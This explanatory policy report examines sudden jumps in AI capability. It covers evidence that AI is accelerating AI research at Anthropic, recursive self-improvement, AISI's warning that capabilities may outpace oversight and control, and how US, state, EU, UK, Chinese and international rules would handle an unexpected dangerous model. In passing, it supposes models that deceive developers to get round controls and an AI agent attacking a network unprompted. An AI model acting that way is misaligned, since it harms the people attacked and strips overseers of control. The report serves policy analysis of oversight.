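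Robot control is a clearer example. Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The same upgrade raised the score on a coding test only from 56.3% to 69.9%. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, rose even faster in 2026, from 0.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup in under six months.

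Such jumps partly result from the scale used to measure capability. Benchmark scores usually rise slowly while nearly every problem is too hard, quickly once the typical problem comes within reach, and slowly again near 100%, so a steady improvement in skill can produce a steep rise in the middle of the range.

Researchers argued about a similar effect a few years earlier. In 2022 Jason Wei, then at Google, and his colleagues described "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small language models and present in larger ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford replied that the method of scoring often created the sudden change. Take a sum with a ten-digit answer, and give credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right 80% of the time will answer correctly in

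0.8^10 ≈ 11%

of cases, if the errors are independent. A model that gets each digit right 95% of the time will succeed in

0.95^10 ≈ 60%.

A score based on single digits would show a modest rise from 80% to 95%.

This is a good reason to distrust leaps in test scores, but it is less reassuring about danger. A computer break-in with ten necessary steps works only if all ten succeed. The same gradual improvement could raise an attacker's chance of success from 11% to 60%, and the victims would experience that as a jump. (Real attackers can often retry a failed step, which makes the change less abrupt.)

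The strongest evidence of unusually fast progress in a dangerous skill also comes from cyber attacks. AISI measures the length of the cyber tasks that AI models can complete on their own. That length had been doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it was doubling in under five, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over a year, doubling every eight months multiplies the length by 2.8, and doubling every five months multiplies it by 5.3. After that year, a company that had planned its defences around the slower rate would face AI models that can complete tasks almost twice as long as it expected.

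The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, describes Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a significant jump in cyber ability. AISI stressed that it tested an early version, Mythos Preview, in controlled conditions and gave the model explicit instructions and access, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A jump in those tests need not mean an equal jump in real attacks. Even so, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may come from better detection.

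### How AI research could speed itself up

A larger jump could come from AI research, where companies already use their own models. If a better model speeds up that work, the next model arrives sooner and can take over more of it. Researchers call the complete form of this process, in which AI systems design their own successors without people, recursive self-improvement (RSI). Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build the next.

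The loop accelerates only if AI saves time faster than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose one generation of models takes six months to develop. Each new generation cuts the time needed for the next by 30%, but the next improvement is 10% harder to find. Each generation then takes 0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77 times as long as the one before, and five of them take

6 + 4.6 + 3.6 + 2.7 + 2.1 ≈ 19 months

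instead of 30. If AI saved only 10% each time, the factor would be 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 and the pace would hardly change. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which case is closer to reality.

A task that AI can't speed up limits the whole process. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, considered these answers very weak evidence. But even a true figure of 12 for part of the work would not make the company 12 times as fast. If AI did 55% of the work 12 times as quickly and left the rest unchanged, the whole would take

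0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.50

of the original time, so research would go twice as fast. If AI did that 55% instantly, the speed-up would still be only 2.2. Any further gain would have to come from the slow remainder, which might include waiting for chips or deciding which experiments are worth running.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success was uneven across types of work. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. OpenAI concludes that people are still central to its research.

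### Evidence from inside Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on whether the loop has begun comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how METR's staff studied the scores of released and unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. In results published on 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

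| Anthropic's pace compared with before | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, including unreleased models |
| 1.7 times | An earlier figure from Anthropic, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.4 times | Including models from other companies |
| 1.1 to 2.9 times | Range from different ways of analysing the benchmarks |
| 1.3 to 3 times | METR's overall range |

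METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to AI. On that estimate, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the first row, and without it Anthropic would have been working at about 1.2 times its earlier pace. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. A burst of hiring or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports that such causes don't explain how long it has lasted.

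The estimate calls for caution for several reasons. The index relies on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement in messier work. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show competitors how to go faster. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said it was hard to know exactly how much AI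 was speeding up the research.

The Institute for Progress notes, however, that Epoch's independent public benchmarking showed no recent acceleration as of August. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi thinks someone who looked only at released models could reasonably see one step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. The acceleration became clear only with the unreleased models. Anthropic finished training one of these, which METR calls Model 3, in August and September, and released a variant of it in November as Fable 5.2. Outsiders who rely on public scores may therefore not see a change of pace until months after it begins.

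### AISI's warning to the prime minister

On 29 November, AISI's two directors raised the same concern in a letter to the British prime minister, which the government published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Their central claim was that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they said they were highly uncertain. They thought that recursive self-improvement had come much closer in recent months, and that there was no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be adequate for much more capable systems.

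According to a fuller summary in Inc. Russia, a business news site, the directors thought that automated research could speed up progress substantially as early as 2027. They cited Anthropic's estimate that its models, under human supervision, did most of the work in 26% of its research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models.

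According to the letter, even partial automation is dangerous. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems as checkers. An error the checkers miss could then affect later generations of models. This danger arises if the work grows faster than the supervision, even without an unusually large increase in any one model's ability.

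The letter also gave reasons why progress might slow. Chips or new training data could run short, and AI systems might remain poor at interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence came from the developers' own assessments. METR, by contrast, saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

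The Institute for Progress raises another possibility, that complete automation of AI research might only keep the current trend going. This is plausible if each improvement is harder to find than the last, because companies may need much more research effort just to maintain their pace. The think tank also considers the opposite case, in which jumps as large as Mythos happen every week or every day. The evidence from 2026 supports some acceleration at one company, but it is much weaker evidence on whether the acceleration will continue to build on itself.

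### How much warning would there be?

Capability thresholds are meant to give warning by linking a test result to extra safeguards. Most concern a particular dangerous skill, but Anthropic also has one for the pace of research. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that Anthropic crosses this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and if the acceleration plausibly comes from AI rather than from extra computing power or other inputs. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

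In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had crossed the threshold. METR reviewed that judgement and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold (METR, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR also found that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). Early in November Anthropic told potential investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. A few days later it released Fable 5.2 without declaring that it had met the threshold.

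Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also objected to Anthropic's decision. Anthropic has a partial defence, because METR's estimate of 1.9 applies to a newer model than the one Anthropic released, though thezvi considers the two fairly close in ability. The multiple also depends on which earlier pace is used as the baseline. If progress averaged 10 points a year before AI helped but reached 12 in its fastest sustained period, a new pace of 19 would be 1.9 times the average but only 1.6 times the fastest.

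The measurement isn't precise enough to settle the argument, because an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 contains the threshold of 2. More data would narrow the interval but take time to collect. In the earlier example of a doubled pace, the index was only 3.5 points ahead of the old trend after three months. If each score could be off by two points, the gain between two models could be off by up to four, so a clear result might take until about the sixth month, when the gap would be seven points. If AI research was accelerating, AI would also progress more in those six months than in any earlier six.

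Tests before release are quicker, and outside organisations including AISI and METR ran them on Fable 5.2. But AISI's directors warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and that some models may never be released. A test timed for public release would come too late if the danger came from research the model had already helped with.

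Some tests also lack a clear point at which anyone should act. In one of Anthropic's biology exercises, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce work done with Mythos 5.2 if they didn't have the model, compared with 8.4 days for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. No submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the next biological threshold, and thezvi agreed. But he wanted to know what result would have crossed it, and he doubted that the method would catch a sudden change in advance.

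METR has also said that its task suite can't reliably measure the longest time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. If the longest tasks in a test took 20 hours, a model that could handle 30-hour projects might get the same score as one that could handle 300-hour projects, so the test could miss a jump in capability beyond that limit.

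OpenAI has proposed perplexity as a measure that all developers could share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and developers could track it early, before the later training that turns the model into a useful assistant. Unlike scores on a set of tasks, it has no fixed ceiling. However, thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little on it. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later training, which perplexity doesn't capture. Differences in training data and in how models divide up text also make results hard to compare across companies.

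Forecasters haven't provided much warning either. According to thezvi, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. In a METR forecast model, AI automates more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032, while leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested complete automation by 2028. AISI's directors warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only after it has started, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

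### Is the probability low?

Some kinds of jump in AI capability are no longer unlikely. Large jumps in single skills have already happened, including at least one in cyber attacks, and another within five years seems more likely than not. The probability of a jump in general ability large enough to overwhelm existing safeguards is much less certain, because there is no past frequency to estimate it from and the evidence of acceleration comes mainly from one company over about a year.

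A jump is also different from a disaster. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a major jump within five years, and a 1-in-500 chance that such a jump leads to a catastrophe. The chance of a catastrophe by this route is

0.5 × 0.002 = 0.1%.

The specialists in the Delphi study thought catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities was far more likely than that, and nobody can show that 1 in 500 is the right figure. The figure also depends on preparation. If safeguards fell behind and it rose to 1 in 50, the chance of a catastrophe would be 1%, even if the chance of a jump stayed the same. On the scale used for accidents in Britain's risk register, the jump in this example would get the highest likelihood score, 5, while the catastrophe would get a 1 with good preparation. An official who saw only the lower score could easily conclude that the preparation was unnecessary.

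## Who must act today if AI capability jumps

Suppose an AI company is testing a new model six weeks before its planned release. The company's engineers expected the model to carry out cyber attacks that would take a skilled person about a day. Instead, it completes attacks that would take a month. Nobody outside the company knows, and the model has not harmed anyone.

A full response has six parts:

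1. Detect: somebody runs the right test and recognises that the result is far above expectations.
2. Be told: a public body learns of the result.
3. Verify: independent experts check that the result is real.
4. Decide: somebody chooses whether the company may release the model, keep using it internally or train it further.
5. Restrict: somebody with the power to do so enforces that choice.
6. Manage the consequences: public bodies protect hospitals, banks and other likely targets in case the model, or a similar one from a competitor, gets out.

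In every country, the developer is responsible for the first task, because nobody else has the model yet. Responsibility for the other five depends on the country and on what the developer has promised. Several governments now have rules about AI incidents, but a surprising test result is not an incident under most of them, so the rules may not apply until after the best time to act.

### Telling the US government

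Most of the leading developers are American, so the US government would probably hear about the result first. The main federal procedure is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. The order directed agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether an unfinished model qualifies. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

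The order required the agencies to set up the procedure within 60 days, but developers can choose whether to use it. There may also be too little time for a full 30-day review. If the company in the example planned to give trusted partners the model two weeks before its public release, they would receive it 28 days after the discovery, so the review would have had to start two days before the discovery. The company could postpone the release, but the order doesn't require it to.

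The order covers only cyber abilities. If a model was unexpectedly good at designing pathogens, its developer could still call someone in government, but the NSA's threshold would not apply.

Outsiders can't check whether the procedure works. As of August, the government had no plans to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The companies that attended a White House meeting that month agreed to the arrangement (Fortune, 2026), but the public doesn't know which models it covers, where the thresholds are or who the trusted partners are. Some of this secrecy is justified, since a detailed test of attack skills could help attackers. But if a company failed to report a model above the threshold, Congress and the press probably wouldn't notice.

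The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps. A major developer might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the danger. A company has reason to decline, since officials could ask probing questions about its model's design and training data, and federal computers holding sensitive details about AI models would attract spies and criminals.

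### What the states require

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

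The six-week example probably falls outside these reporting deadlines. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their developer to get round its controls outside a test of that behaviour. A model that performs an authorised test far too well has done neither. The developer does have to send the emergency office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally, normally every three months. If the discovery came at a random point in a 90-day cycle, the chance that the next summary would be due before the release 42 days later is

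42 ÷ 90 ≈ 47%.

The law is more useful for holding the developer to its own promises. If the developer's published framework rules out releasing a model above some threshold, releasing one anyway can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million. That is only 0.2% of the $500 million that a six-month delay cost the developer in the earlier example. The developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. SB 53 gives no California official the power to stop a release.

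New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline than SB 53 for reporting safety incidents, at 72 hours, and larger penalties for repeated violations, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it depends largely on incidents and published safety plans. Congress could also override state laws. One draft federal bill would have done so, but according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, that provision put off most Democrats and all but ended the bill's chances in the current Congress.

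### Checking the result

If the company did call Washington, the main civilian experts would be at a small centre in the Commerce Department. In autumn 2026 the government renamed it from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let the centre test their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). All five agreements are voluntary.

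The centre's staff are well regarded. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research on OpenAI's language models. But Transformer notes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies is legally required to follow the centre's advice. If the centre tells a developer that a result is real and alarming, the developer can still release the model.

Money is short too. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the centre's funding at $10 million in the 2026 financial year, the same as in each of the previous two. (Transformer gives about $15 million, because it includes half of a two-year loan.) If the five companies each submitted a model every two months, the centre would have 30 models a year to check and, on the lower figure,

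$10 million ÷ 30 ≈ $333,000

for each, with nothing left for its other work. That might pay for a short check of a familiar skill. It would be a very small budget for finding out whether a model had gained a skill that nobody expected. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it will need nearer $100 million a year.

The centre also lacks a permanent leader and has stopped publishing its results, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been reporting informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that the government planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

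Critics fear that the White House could alter or withhold an inconvenient result. But the move could also help test results reach the people who decide. In the six-week example, reporting directly to the White House might save several days. Giving the centre both access to the president's advisers and a duty to tell Congress about serious findings would address most of the critics' concern.

### Who would decide in the United States

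By default, the developer decides how to respond. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits that each company sets for itself. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to the next stage of developing the company's latest model so that the company could make it safer, WSOC-TV reported. A company that discovered a jump could also delay, or it could decide that its existing safeguards were good enough.

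Six American companies have made a newer set of promises. On 29 September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers
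- an internal team that checks those controls and makes sure that problems get fixed
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

The four layers would help inside the company. The unexpected result should reach the internal team and then the board committee, whose members have less to lose from a delay than the managers who planned the release. But none of the layers involves telling the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord also sets no common testing method and provides no government-appointed auditor, so two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same model.

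Trump called the accord morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. By early November his administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the person in government who might coordinate a decision. Trump chose him in early October to lead a new Super Intelligence Force (Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Its vice chairs are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The vice president and the defence secretary are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump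 launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton could therefore bring the right people together quickly.

So far, though, the Force's main job is to write a report, due by early 2027. It has 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the federal government should do. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* adds that the Force will recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing authorities. Under its reported charter, the Force will also consider whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of security breaches, hacking and attempts to bypass safeguards. Even if adopted, that duty would not cover the company in the example, which has had no breach.

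### The power the government has used

The federal government has one binding way to restrict a model, which is export controls, although Congress did not write them for this purpose. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

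Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the order's two legal grounds: a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. The law firm doubts that these authorize the order, because Commerce had maintained in three published opinions that using software remotely, without receiving a copy, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the existing law may not cover it. An American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

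Commerce exempted a list of trusted partners from the Mythos restriction on 26 June. It withdrew the remaining controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Speed is the strongest argument for this power. A department can send a letter in a day, and according to S&P Global (2026), the Commerce official in charge of export controls told a congressional committee that no review by other agencies was necessary.

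Moving that fast meant relying less on experts. Staff at the testing centre had apparently tested the model days before Anthropic switched it off, but according to Transformer, their work seems to have had little influence on the outcome, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) calls the order part of an ad hoc regulatory regime. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive* warns that without broader safety rules, Commerce may be able to act only through private letters to individual companies, which leave everyone else unsure what the danger is.

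An export letter is also poorly suited to the six-week example. It could stop the company from giving foreign customers access and bar foreign employees from the project, but American employees could keep using the model to write code or help design its successor. The June letter stopped all use only because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. A developer that had prepared for such a letter could comply and keep serving Americans.

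Officials can also ask a developer to limit a release. In June another developer showed the government its new models and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. Such requests avoid the legal problems and can work before release. They depend on the developer's goodwill, which may be weaker if a competitor is about to release something similar.

### Limiting the damage in the United States

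The order of June 2026 gives federal agencies useful work against cyber attacks even if nobody restricts the model. It directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to find and check software weaknesses and distribute repairs in order of priority. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, must help hospitals, local banks and utilities get defensive tools, including access to the most capable models where appropriate. If the company in the example shared its model with the clearinghouse, defenders could use the six weeks to repair the weaknesses the model had found.

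This is probably the best developed part of the American response, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for funds for the clearinghouse in the next financial year. There is no equivalent for other dangerous AI skills. Software companies can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a defence against a new pathogen may take months to develop and produce.

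Somebody might also steal the model before release. A presidential memorandum of 5 June directs the defence and energy secretaries and intelligence leaders to help companies secure their data centres through shared information, joint testing and technical support. As the Congressional Research Service describes it, the memorandum relies on working with industry rather than setting a compulsory standard.

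### The European Union

Of these jurisdictions, only the European Union has a law that explicitly lets officials test and restrict a dangerous general-purpose model. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which normally means models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

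It also has to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of passing the computing threshold or learning that the model will pass it. Officials then know that a large model is coming, but not whether it is unexpectedly good at hacking. A jump in capability that came from better training methods would not trigger a new notice.

A voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, fills part of this gap. It explains how developers can meet the Act's duties. Companies that follow its safety chapter assess four specified risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. They normally have to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the European market. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only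 the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that hasn't signed must still obey the Act, but it can propose its own way of doing so.

In the six-week example, a signatory could therefore keep the result from the Commission for almost the whole period. The incident rules would not help, because a serious incident under the Act involves actual harm, such as a death or serious disruption to critical infrastructure. The Code's deadlines for first reports range from two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

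Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and ask for access to the model's source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce it, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is

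0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million,

enough to make a delay worth considering.

The Commission's powers before a model's release are uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But an explanatory passage in the Act calls for developers to evaluate systemic-risk models before first selling them, and the Code covers a model's whole life. A developer with a product to sell in Europe has good reason to cooperate early. If the developer instead kept the model for internal use in California, the Commission would have a much weaker legal case and no practical way to enforce a restriction.

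The Commission's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can also formally alert it to a model that seems to pose a serious risk. That would help if an employee or an outside tester raised the alarm. Once harm had begun, national governments would handle most of the response, and EU law provides a network for their cyber agencies to coordinate during large attacks.

### The United Kingdom

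Britain has more experts than the US government but no equivalent of the Commission's powers. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times that of the American centre. AISI's staff have again had access to major American models before release, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. They might well be the first people outside the company to see the result, and could probably verify it better than any other public body. But AISI has no statutory power to demand a model and can't order anyone to delay one.

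AISI does have influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. Transformer notes that the published safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by AISI and none found by the American centre. A developer that values this help has a reason to keep sending AISI its models, but that reason would be weakest when the developer expected AISI to advise against a profitable release.

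In October the government promised stronger protection. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control, and promised to legislate "wherever necessary". The government said it would consider legal protections and ways to report serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, replied that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She added that any duty to report incidents might apply only to their victims, such as operators of essential services.

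The distinction matters in the six-week example because there is no victim yet. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers plan to pass, would require essential services and others to report serious attacks within 24 hours. It would also bring data centres and managed IT providers under cyber security rules. A hospital hit by an AI-assisted attack would have to tell the authorities, but as ministers describe the bill, the company that built the model used in the attack would not have to warn them beforehand.

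It is now clearer who would decide how Britain should respond. On 30 November Burnham announced an AI Cabinet committee, which he will chair. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* describes the committee's purpose as making the most of AI's opportunities while managing the technology safely. Ministers are collectively responsible for what a Cabinet committee decides, so this one could settle which department should warn hospitals, which should talk to the developer and who should pay. That would clear up much of the confusion that followed the break-up of the science department.

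A jump in AI capability doesn't give ministers new legal powers. The prime minister could phone the head of the company, as he phoned Amodei and the chairman of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis, in late November, but he could not order an American company to keep its model off the market. The Civil Contingencies Act lets ministers make temporary regulations if an emergency has happened or is about to happen. Lawyers could argue for weeks over whether a test result in San Francisco meets that condition, and the regulations would have little effect on a company with its staff and computers abroad. They might be more useful against a developer with staff in London, such as Google DeepMind.

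The latest budget added £500 million for defence to an earlier £200 million. The new money will pay for tests of the most capable models, AI-based cyber defences, and better protection of local public services such as schools and hospitals. Burnham also asked for a rapid review of every department's cyber defences after an attack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline. If a dangerous model got out, the existing lead departments would handle the damage to their own sectors, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them.

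The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes commentators who welcomed the prime minister's personal involvement but thought it came late. The committee could lose importance if Burnham leaves or turns to something else, because the government had published no legal requirement for the committee to meet when AISI reports a jump in AI capability.

### China

In early 2025, China published a revised version of its main national emergency plan that added AI security to the dangers officials should prepare for. The plan already covered natural disasters, industrial accidents and epidemics. Including AI gives officials at every level a reason to prepare for emergencies caused by AI, which Britain's public list of lead departments does not.

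An emergency plan is most useful for the last of the six tasks. It can help officials decide who restores a failed power supply, but they need other rules to learn what a company has found in its laboratory. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies offering services that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, can order a company that breaks the rules to suspend its service.

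This gives China a binding check before many public launches, which the United States lacks. But the rules don't apply to models that aren't offered to the public in China, so a developer could discover that its model has a dangerous skill and keep using the model internally without the check. The assessments also concentrate on illegal content, discrimination and privacy, so a model could pass them all and still be unusually good at breaking into computers.

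The clearest commitments on dangerous skills are voluntary. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies promised to test their models for safety and to set up teams to do so. The Chinese state could probably stop a developer faster than a Western government could stop one of its own, because Chinese officials have many informal ways to pressure companies. But that power helps only if officials learn of a capability jump in time, and a manager who expects the state to seize or suspend the model has a reason to delay telling them.

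### Between governments

None of these governments can order a developer in another country to stop its work there. If an American company delayed its model because of the jump, a Chinese company might reach the same level of capability a few months later. The American government would want to warn the Chinese company without explaining how to reproduce the capability.

In September 2026, after a summit between Trump and President Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents, along with a regular dialogue. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding if, for example, an American AI agent attacked a Chinese network without being told to. It would help less if an unreleased model turned out to have an unexpected skill, because each government could choose whether to disclose the finding, and the other could not inspect the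 model to check it. A few days later, on 29 September, Trump told reporters that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews.

Britain leads the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, in 2027 and wants members to sign a wider agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", at a summit that November. Burnham has proposed four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about the risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept from people who would misuse it. AISI plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami.

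The second and third principles cover being told of a jump and verifying it, the two tasks that now depend most on the developer's goodwill. Agreement will be hard to reach because Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and the United States is a G20 member and home to most of the companies concerned. G20 declarations are also political promises rather than treaties. Even if every member signed in November 2027, the compact would come too late to help with a jump in 2026 or most of 2027.

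In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments and others discuss the subject. The panel summarises published research each year and does not give governments instructions. Its reports could help countries agree on what counts as a dangerous skill. But the panel has no right to see an unreleased model, and a yearly report is too slow for a six-week decision.

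### Where responsibility runs out

The table below applies these laws and agreements to the company that found an unexpected skill six weeks before release. "Binding" means a law requires the body or the developer to act, or lets an official compel action. "None" means no law or agreement discussed here gives anyone the task.

The early gaps do more harm than their number suggests, because each task depends on the one before. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the developer tells a government promptly, and the same chance that experts verify the result, that somebody decides in time, and that the restriction holds. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence works

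0.8^4 ≈ 41%

of the time. A reliable duty to tell the government would raise that to 0.8^3, or about 51%, without any improvement in the later steps. In December 2026 no jurisdiction in the table had a binding duty to report an unexpected dangerous skill on the day a developer discovered it.

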